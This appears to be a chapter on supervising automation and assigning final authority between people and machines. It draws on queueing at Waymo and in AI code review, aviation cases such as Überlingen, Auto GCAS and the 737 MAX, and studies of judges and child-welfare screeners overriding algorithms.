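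A schedule can also help with the opposite problem, too little involvement. Parasuraman, Mouloua and colleagues tested 18 non-pilots on a flight simulation in which automation watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed faults. In an earlier experiment, people had detected more than 75% of faults when they watched the gauges themselves, but only about 32% of those the automation missed. After 40 minutes with the automation, some participants watched the gauges by hand for 10 minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected about 62% of the faults it missed, up from about 35%. Giving the manual period only to people who were doing badly was about as effective as giving it to everyone. The benefit gradually faded, but in a further study it lasted when participants got a second manual period. Experienced pilots also benefited.

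### One person and many machines

A cockpit computer relieves a busy pilot of some tasks, but when one person supervises many machines, the machines can cause the overload. This can happen to remote staff who handle requests from self-driving cars and to programmers who approve the actions of several software agents at once.

Suppose one person supports 20 machines. Each machine sends one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer, so the person has 40 minutes of work an hour, a load of 67%. If the requests triple, the person has 120 minutes of work an hour, a load of 200%. The person can answer only 30 of the 60 requests, so the queue grows by 30 every hour until the surge ends. After one hour, a new request waits an hour for an answer. If the requests then return to normal, the person can answer only 10 more than arrive each hour and needs three hours to catch up.

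Waits become long well before the load reaches 100%. In the simplest queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before an answer begins is:

wait = time per request × load ÷ (1 − load)

Increasing the number of machines from 20 to 27 raises the person's load from 67% to 90% and the wait from 4 minutes to 18. A manager who adds machines until the person has almost no idle time will therefore make every machine wait much longer.

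Sharing requests among a large team reduces these waits if the requests are unrelated, because some machines are usually quiet while others are busy. It does not help much if a single cause affects all the machines. Ten people supporting 200 machines also have a load of 67%, and if requests from every machine triple, their load also rises to 200%. The team would need 30 people to return to 67%.

A designer can reduce the surge by making the deferral rule depend on the queue. The insurance office's 6% threshold for ordinary claims included 4% for the person's time ($2 out of the $50 cost of an error). If a long queue means that each extra claim causes $5 worth of delay, that 4% becomes 14% ($7 out of $50), and the threshold rises to 16%. The machine then keeps more claims while people are busy, as Chu and Rouse's computer took on more work when events piled up. If the machine's extra errors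 would be intolerable, the office needs more staff or fewer claims instead.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply and formed a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion.

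Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help the company's cars worldwide. If each request took one minute, they could answer at most 70 a minute across all cities. There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. But SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled while waiting for confirmation, calling the number a trade secret. Without that number or the number of requests, outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the staff were.

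Staff shortages may not have been the only cause. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company. Extra staff could not have helped a car without a connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, said that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required one.

The cars' fallback, the safe action a machine takes when no person responds, was to stop. That may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once can block traffic, including emergency vehicles. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That would be difficult with a system that handles each request separately.

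The extra work then fell on the city. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Police officers had to help clear the cars from at least four intersections and sometimes moved them themselves, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

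Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the queue. Requesting confirmation can make sense for each car but work badly for the whole fleet, because a power cut makes many cars send the same request when traffic is already at its worst. The engineer Missy Cummings says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how such companies use remote help.

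Waymo's main remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In effect, people answer the question once for the whole fleet instead of once per car. This works for a surge that somebody has foreseen, but an earthquake or a large fire might raise different questions. Waymo's taxis were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Afterward the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

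### Code review falls behind

The queue at Waymo was easy to see because it blocked the streets. People checking a machine's work can keep the queue short by checking less carefully, which makes the overload much harder to notice.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. The company reached the goal after ten months:

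| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by only about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.67), not much faster than the number of reviewers did. The amount of careful review therefore seems to have depended on how many people were available, while the amount of code grew much faster. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully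 and approve it without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the problems may take longer to appear.

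Other developers describe similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which reports that the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. This removes the review queue, but it also removes a human reviewer's chance to stop a bad change before it goes in.

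The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway in that direction late in the period, when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and track the code that people no longer review.

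## Deciding who has the last word

When the software company let an AI tool approve some code changes automatically, it gave the tool final authority over those changes. Final authority belongs to the party whose decision prevails when a person and a machine disagree. The party doing the work does not always have it. An autopilot flies an airliner in cruise, but the pilot can disconnect it. In some fighters the pilot flies, but a computer can take control just before the aircraft would hit the ground.

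Many designers start from the principle that a person should always have the last word. Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doubts that it should hold in every situation. On the ten-level scale of automation, people keep final authority only up to level 5, because from level 6 the machine can act without their approval.

### The case for people

Designers cannot foresee every situation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of NASA design guidelines, cites accidents in which the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. One was the crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 landing at Bangalore. An alarm for equipment faults does not help in such cases because nothing has failed, so safety depends on a person who sees the wider situation. But authority to intervene helps only if people notice the problem early enough to use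 it, and the Bangalore crew had that authority and still crashed.

People can also correct a design error while it is happening. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow froze. The flight computers calculated from the false readings that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots had no direct way to overrule the computers and had to keep the stick pulled back to hold the aircraft level. They eventually disabled the automatic stall protection by switching off one of the units supplying the false data.

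Another argument for giving people the last word concerns responsibility. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. It would be unfair to hold pilots responsible for outcomes they had no power to change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The argument therefore supports only authority that a person can really use, and half a second is too little time to use a veto.

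Legitimacy also matters in public decisions. The law gives judges the power to jail someone before trial, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A risk score may be more accurate, but nobody has given it that power. This argument does not depend on error rates, so it still holds if the software improves. However, it gives no reason to expect people to make better decisions, and it has little force in a cockpit, where passengers mainly want the stall prevented, whether by a pilot or by software.

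### The case against

Each of these arguments assumes that a person can act and has reliable judgment, but some people are too slow or unconscious. Shneiderman, who generally favors strong human control, also warns against too much of it, citing train controls that stop drivers from taking curves too fast and ignition locks that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars. Letting drivers override an ignition lock would defeat its purpose, because the drivers most likely to override it are the ones it is meant to stop.

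People who are awake and have plenty of time can still do harm if they are usually wrong when they disagree with the machine. Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and gets 5 wrong. A person who can override it catches 60% of those errors but also overturns 4% of the 95 correct decisions:

| Per 100 decisions | Machine alone | With human override |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 5 | 2 |
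| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 3.8 |
| Total errors | 5 | 5.8 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 10 and a wrong override costs 1 | 50 | 23.8 |

The override increases the number of errors but cuts the harm they cause by more than half. Which result matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a machine approves bridge designs, a missed flaw could kill people, while wrongly overriding an approval might only add a week of checking.

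More generally, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that people catch, w the share of its correct decisions that they overturn, and R the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a wrong override. An override is worth having when

e × c × R > (1 − e) × w

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, R is 1. The break-even value of w is then 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%, so a person who wrongly overturns 4% of correct decisions does slightly more harm than good. If R is 10, the break-even value is ten times as high, about 32%.

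In the example, 3 of the 6.8 overrides (44%) are right. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, overriding reduces total harm as long as more than one override in 11 is right. An assessor who learns that most of a person's overrides are wrong still needs to know how much harm each kind of error does before recommending that the person lose the power to override.

With R at 10 and the same person, overriding stops being worthwhile once the machine's error rate falls below about 0.66%, or one error in 150 decisions. If the machine makes one error in 200, the cost per 100 decisions is 5 when it works alone and about 6 when the person can override it. Most of the person's overrides are then wrong, because the machine makes so few errors to catch.

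A designer can also make overriding harder, for example by requiring a second person to approve each override. Suppose this cuts wrong overrides from 4% to 1% but also cuts the share of errors caught from 60% to 50%. Total errors fall from 5.8 to 3.45, but the cost rises from 23.8 to about 26, because the extra half a missed error adds more cost than avoiding almost three wrong overrides saves. Requiring a second approval is therefore a bad idea here, though it would be a good one if the two kinds of error cost about the same.

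The calculation leaves out wages and delay. It also treats the person's rates as fixed, though someone who rarely sees errors may get worse at catching them.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. When pilots steer through a computer, the computer can keep the aircraft inside that range. On the A320 and later Airbus airliners, the computers normally stop pilots from exceeding the main limits, such as a bank of 67 degrees or a load of 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard they push the stick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel resists once the aircraft banks past 35 degrees, but a pilot can bank further by using more force.

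A hard limit lets a frightened pilot use all the aircraft's performance without judging how close it is to its limits. When an A320 lost both engines and came down in the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without stalling the aircraft. The same protection also reduced the effect of his commands to raise the nose.

Supporters of limits that pilots can exceed point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. During the recovery the aircraft pulled about five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would normally allow. The force damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed safely. It is hard to know whether a gentler pull would have been enough to end the dive. A hard limit on banking might also have prevented the dive, which began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power.

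Accident rates do not settle the dispute, because airliners from both makers rarely crash and differ in many other ways. Hard limits look better where the sensors are very reliable and pilots have almost no reason to exceed the limit. They can fail when the sensors are wrong, as on the Bilbao flight, so a designer who chooses them should give the crew a quick way to switch them off. Giving pilots the last word depends on their knowing what they are overriding, and the first crews of Boeing's 737 MAX did not.

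A design in which neither the person nor the machine clearly has priority may be the most dangerous. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. The pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then continued the landing without properly canceling the command. The pilot kept pushing the nose down and the autopilot kept raising it until the aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. Almost any clear rule would have been better, such as disconnecting the autopilot as soon as the pilot pushed hard against it.

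### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. In Zurich, a single air traffic controller was on duty while a colleague rested. The controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb", while the Boeing's announced "descend".

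The Boeing's crew began to descend within about two seconds. On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out the instruction to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's TCAS first issued the instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's BFU listed the crew's decision to continue descending as an immediate cause, but it also faulted the rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), US rules clearly told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but international rules did not address the conflict. Two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in similar circumstances 17 months earlier, after a trainee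 controller contradicted the advice from TCAS. Regulators had left the question open for years, so pilots had to decide within seconds whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

Other incidents showed the same weakness. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), a safety notice that the European air traffic agency was already preparing when the collision happened, describes seven events. In five, an inadequate response to a TCAS instruction reduced safety, and in the other two an accurate response greatly improved it. In at least one event, a controller had given an instruction opposite to TCAS's. EUROCONTROL chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how often pilots who disobey TCAS are wrong.

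The case for giving TCAS the last word is stronger than for most warning systems because the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. A crew that does the opposite of its instruction moves toward an aircraft whose crew is obeying. In the override calculation, R may then be well below 1, because a wrong override can cause a collision. The investigators, whose report FlightGlobal quotes, concluded that under the system's philosophy the only procedure after an instruction is to follow it.

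International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The exception lets pilots use their own judgment, for example if following TCAS would take the aircraft into a mountain. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS maneuver, and the pilot can still disconnect it.

### When the pilot cannot act

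Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target or pass out in a tight turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the Air Force and NASA, and the F-16 has carried it since late 2014.

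The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed maneuver. The system began the recovery, and the student woke partway through and pulled harder.

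In the latest count, quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the company credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is the manufacturer's own count, and it leaves out any times the system pulled up needlessly. But saves like the student's are easier to verify than most claims about safety equipment, because an unconscious pilot diving toward the ground cannot recover the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the share of such crashes that the system can prevent at 98%, which would leave very few for a better system to prevent.

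Pilots can accept a machine that takes control from them because it acts only at the last moment. They often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted early would keep interrupting them and they might switch it off. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In the version Inagaki describes, the computer first gives a "pull up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. The system waits until the pilot has almost no time left to react. A healthy pilot who had seen the ground coming would already have pulled up by then, so inaction suggests that the pilot is incapacitated or unaware of the danger.

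A warning alone cannot save an unconscious pilot. The system the US Navy has used on its Super Hornets and Growlers only alerts pilots and gives them guidance, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy has since decided to install automatic recovery on both.

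Garmin's Autoland takes control of small civilian aircraft for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there while avoiding terrain and bad weather, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure.

Garmin Autoland's first emergency use came on December 20, 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with only two pilots on board. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged. Both pilots stayed conscious and were ready to take over, but they decided to leave the automation on because they were in cloud over mountains,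 with ice forming, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

Autoland had started because low cabin pressure can knock pilots out, but these pilots were fine. Its automatic radio messages still reported "pilot incapacitation", and the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. According to a pilot in another aircraft, one of the King Air's pilots briefly got through on the emergency frequency. The operator also gave the system's "all-or-nothing" design as a reason for leaving it on. The pilots could not take back only the radio or the choice of airport while Autoland kept flying. A partial override would have suited them better and let them tell the controllers they were awake.

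The landing is encouraging, but it was Autoland's only recorded emergency activation as of October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, according to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). It also did not involve an incapacitated pilot, the situation for which Garmin designed the system. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that Garmin has said the system performed as expected and the company is learning from the event.

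### When time runs out

Inagaki argues that authority should sometimes pass to the machine even when the person is awake and competent. The example is an engine failure during takeoff. The crew should stop if the plane is below the decision speed, called V1, and continue if it is above. Near V1, they have only a second or two to recognize the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and, if stopping, pull back the throttles.

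Inagaki built a mathematical model of this decision. In the model, a sensor may give a false alert, and the pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is true. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. By comparing expected losses, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

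Who should decide whether to abort a takeoff can depend on the plane's speed, because the pilot has less time to think as the plane accelerates. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer is right 90% of the time at any speed, while a pilot is right 97% of the time with five seconds to think but only 75% of the time with one second. The pilot does worse partly because a correct decision to stop is useless after V1, when it is too late to stop safely on the runway. If all mistakes are equally bad, authority should pass to the computer at the speed where the pilot's chance of being right falls below 90%.

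Instead of taking authority from the pilot, designers can make the decision easier. When a display reads "engine failure", the pilot still has to work out whether to stop or go, based on whether the aircraft has reached V1. In Inagaki's analysis, the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "go" or "abort". But in a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions made with better displays were still less accurate than those made when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

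A simulation of a reactor emergency also counts against insisting on human approval. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modeled the procedure for a burst tube in a steam generator, in which operators have to close off a pipe. They compared a computer that waits for approval (level 5), one that allows a limited time for a veto (level 6), and one that acts and then informs the operator (level 7). Level 6 finished soonest on average, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Anyone choosing among them for a plant would also need to know how often each version closed the wrong valve.

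Inagaki's proof is good evidence against a rule that people must always decide, since one realistic exception is enough to refute it. It is a weaker reason to automate a particular takeoff, because the result depends on how often the sensor is wrong and how often pilots hesitate. The engine-failure model also does not cover other problems, such as the false stall warning that led the Texas International DC-9 crew to abandon their takeoff. Shifting authority between pilot and machine adds another difficulty, because the pilot has to know at every moment who is in charge.

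### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Courts and public agencies usually give people the last word over an algorithm, and those people usually have time to use it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Comparing the judges' accuracy with the algorithm's is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore developed a method that estimates accuracy when outcomes are known only for released defendants.

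When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. The results seriously weaken any defense of human authority based on accuracy alone. But the study measured accuracy by defendants' misconduct before trial, and a judge may properly care about other things, such as what jail would do to a defendant's children.

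Another bail study had the opposite result. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Whether people should be able to overrule an algorithm evidently depends on the algorithm, the court and the individual judge, so a court has to measure how well its own judges and algorithm perform.

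The best evidence for letting people override the machine comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which hotline reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the computer show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the computer when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

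Other evidence probably made this possible. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score that did not fit stood out. The computer's mistake came from faulty inputs that did not affect what the workers knew. A bail judge has no such advantage if most of what the judge learns is already in the algorithm's data. The Allegheny result shows that people can resist this kind of error, not that they made better decisions overall.

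Later work in the county found a benefit of having workers decide that accuracy alone would not reveal. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points when workers made the decisions.

Governments often require human oversight without such evidence. Green examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The Allegheny workers are an exception to Green's finding,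 but their case supports his demand for evidence. Later laws, including the European Union's AI Act, still rely on people's power to override.

### Assigning authority task by task

A single rule for a whole system would give the wrong answer for some of its tasks. A designer can instead take each task in turn:

1. Work out the time margin. If people cannot act in time, give the machine the last word in the moment and let people control it beforehand, through its limits and testing. If the margin shrinks during the task, as it does on takeoff, set the point at which authority passes.
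2. Find out whether the person could be unconscious, drunk or otherwise unable to judge. If so, let the machine act when the person does not respond or fails a test, and let a capable person cancel the action.
3. List the information that each party has and the other lacks. A person who knows nothing more than the machine has little reason to overrule it, except to catch a fault in the machine.
4. Measure how many machine errors people catch and how many correct decisions they overturn, then put in the costs. Repeat this when the machine improves.
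5. Check whether anyone else relies on the decision. If two crews or two machines have to act together, give them all the same rule and allow very few exceptions.
6. Check whether the law or the public requires an accountable person to decide. If so, keep that person in charge even where the machine is somewhat more accurate, and use training and feedback to improve the person's overrides.
7. Write down who prevails, how the other party can object, and what happens if nobody responds. Show the operator who is in charge whenever that can change.

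When a hospital pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the nurse may need to have the last word on some doses but not others. The nurse enters a dose, and the pump compares it with limits that the hospital has set. If the dose is high but plausible, the pump can give a warning that the nurse can override, because the nurse may know that the patient has built up a tolerance, and there is time to check. The pump should reject a dose that is a hundred times too high, and the nurse should have to ask a pharmacist to change the limit, because a misplaced decimal point is much more likely than a medical reason and the mistake could kill the patient. The hospital can use the pump's records of overrides to help find warnings that nurses nearly always dismiss correctly, and adjust the limits that trigger them.

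## Building and testing the takeover

A person who has the last word still needs a working way to use it. A takeover has five steps: the machine or the person detects a problem, a warning goes out, the person works out what is happening, control passes, and both sides confirm who has it. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a review of research on cockpits, points out that operators may have to recover quickly, accurately and confidently from the failure of a machine they have learned to rely on. Each step involves a different design choice and tends to fail in a different way:

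| Step | Main design choice | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | What to monitor, and with how many sensors | A faulty sensor gives a believable reading |
| Warning the person | How early, how loud and how many alerts | No warning, or a dozen at once |
| Regaining the picture | What the display shows first | The person treats the wrong problem |
| Passing control | Which action triggers it | The control is too stiff, or a nudge sets it off |
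| Confirming who has control | What each side must do to confirm | Both sides act, or neither does |

A machine can report only the problems its designers built it to detect, and only while the check is running. On some DC-9s, the warning for wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) stayed off for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. Gawron describes a DC-9 that crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994 after meeting severe wind shear at 275 feet with its flaps moving. Adding sensors helps, but two sensors can only reveal a disagreement. A third usually shows which one is wrong.

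In a silent disengagement, the machine stops working and nobody notices, as happened on the Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty landing gear light when one of them apparently nudged the control column, which switched off the function holding their altitude. A chime sounded for half a second as the aircraft began to sink, but nobody reacted, and the crash killed 101 people. An alarm that continues until someone acknowledges it is much harder to miss.

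Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. Blocked airspeed probes led to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly identifying the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board cites this finding in its 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*.

A person can also misread a clear display. Before a crash near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and the plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At a normal approach speed, that is about four times as fast as a 3.3-degree descent. Gawron notes that the two settings looked very similar on the display.

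When a machine passes control to a person, it should hand over a situation the person can manage. On the China Airlines 747 that fell toward the Pacific, the autopilot had been countering the pull caused by a failed engine, which hid how close the aircraft was to rolling over until the captain disconnected the autopilot. The action that passes control also has to be easy to do on purpose and hard to do by accident.

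When one pilot hands control to another, the first says "you have control" and the second replies "I have control". Takeovers from machines need something similar. At Nagoya, the pilots believed they had fully disengaged the mode that was raising the nose, so they and the autopilot were both controlling the plane. Near Miami, the crew thought the autopilot was holding their altitude, so no one was holding it. It is usually safest for each side to keep control until the other has confirmed taking it.

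### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, although the pilots on both flights had an override. Pilots trim an airliner by tilting the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

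Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. A pair of cutout switches stopped it completely but also cut power to the thumb switches, which left the pilots only a wheel they had to turn by hand. MCAS did not operate with the flaps extended.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta got a false reading from the sensor. The captain noticed the aircraft trimming itself nose-down and used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When the captain switched the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

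A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS began again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

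Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* why the crew found this so hard to diagnose. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The stall warning and the disagreement between the displays came first and suggested a problem with airspeed. Pulling back on the column normally stops a runaway nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had set up MCAS to disable that protection while it was active. Pulling back would therefore sometimes work and sometimes not, for no reason the pilots could see.

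The captain countered one activation after another but never mentioned it aloud. The aircraft was flying properly when the captain handed over control. The pilots agreed that the first officer was now flying, but the first officer may not have known that the aircraft needed constant trimming to keep flying properly. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on March 10, 2019, were in a better position than the Lion Air crew because US regulators had since ordered a revised procedure requiring pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows that the first officer suggested the switches 1 minute and 52 seconds after the stall warning began, and the captain agreed at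 once. But MCAS had already pushed the trim well nose-down, and the switches cut the electric power that could have reversed it. About 70 seconds later the first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) describes tests of the trim wheel, which the crew of Flight 302 would have had to turn about 40 times to restore the trim. At roughly their trim setting, pilots in a training simulator could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at all at 250 or 300. Flight 302 was flying at about 340. On a test rig, the wheel took about 9 pounds of force to turn on the ground and 21 pounds at 340 knots with the aircraft in trim. With the trim 1.5 units off, it took 30 to 40 pounds, and nobody could turn it with one hand. Flight 302's trim was 2.5 units off, which the rig could not reproduce.

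The same sensor fault contributed to the aircraft's high speed. It made the captain's altitude read too low, so the automatic throttle left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the crew did not reduce it by hand. The fault therefore triggered the automation's error, made the problem harder to diagnose and, through the added speed, made the backup control harder to move.

The crew flew with the electric trim off for 2 minutes and 33 seconds, pulling on the columns with an average force of 94 pounds, according to FlightGlobal. Someone then apparently switched the trim power back on, perhaps to use the thumb switches again, though the investigators did not give a reason. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed within about half a minute.

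### Having an override and being able to use it

An assessor can put the same four questions to any override:

| Question | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 |
|---|---|
| Can people tell that they need it? | Yes, but it took almost two minutes |
| Can they operate it? | They could move the switches but not the wheel |
| Does it leave them something they can manage? | No, the aircraft remained badly out of trim |
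| Does the machine stay off? | Only while the cutout switches stayed off |

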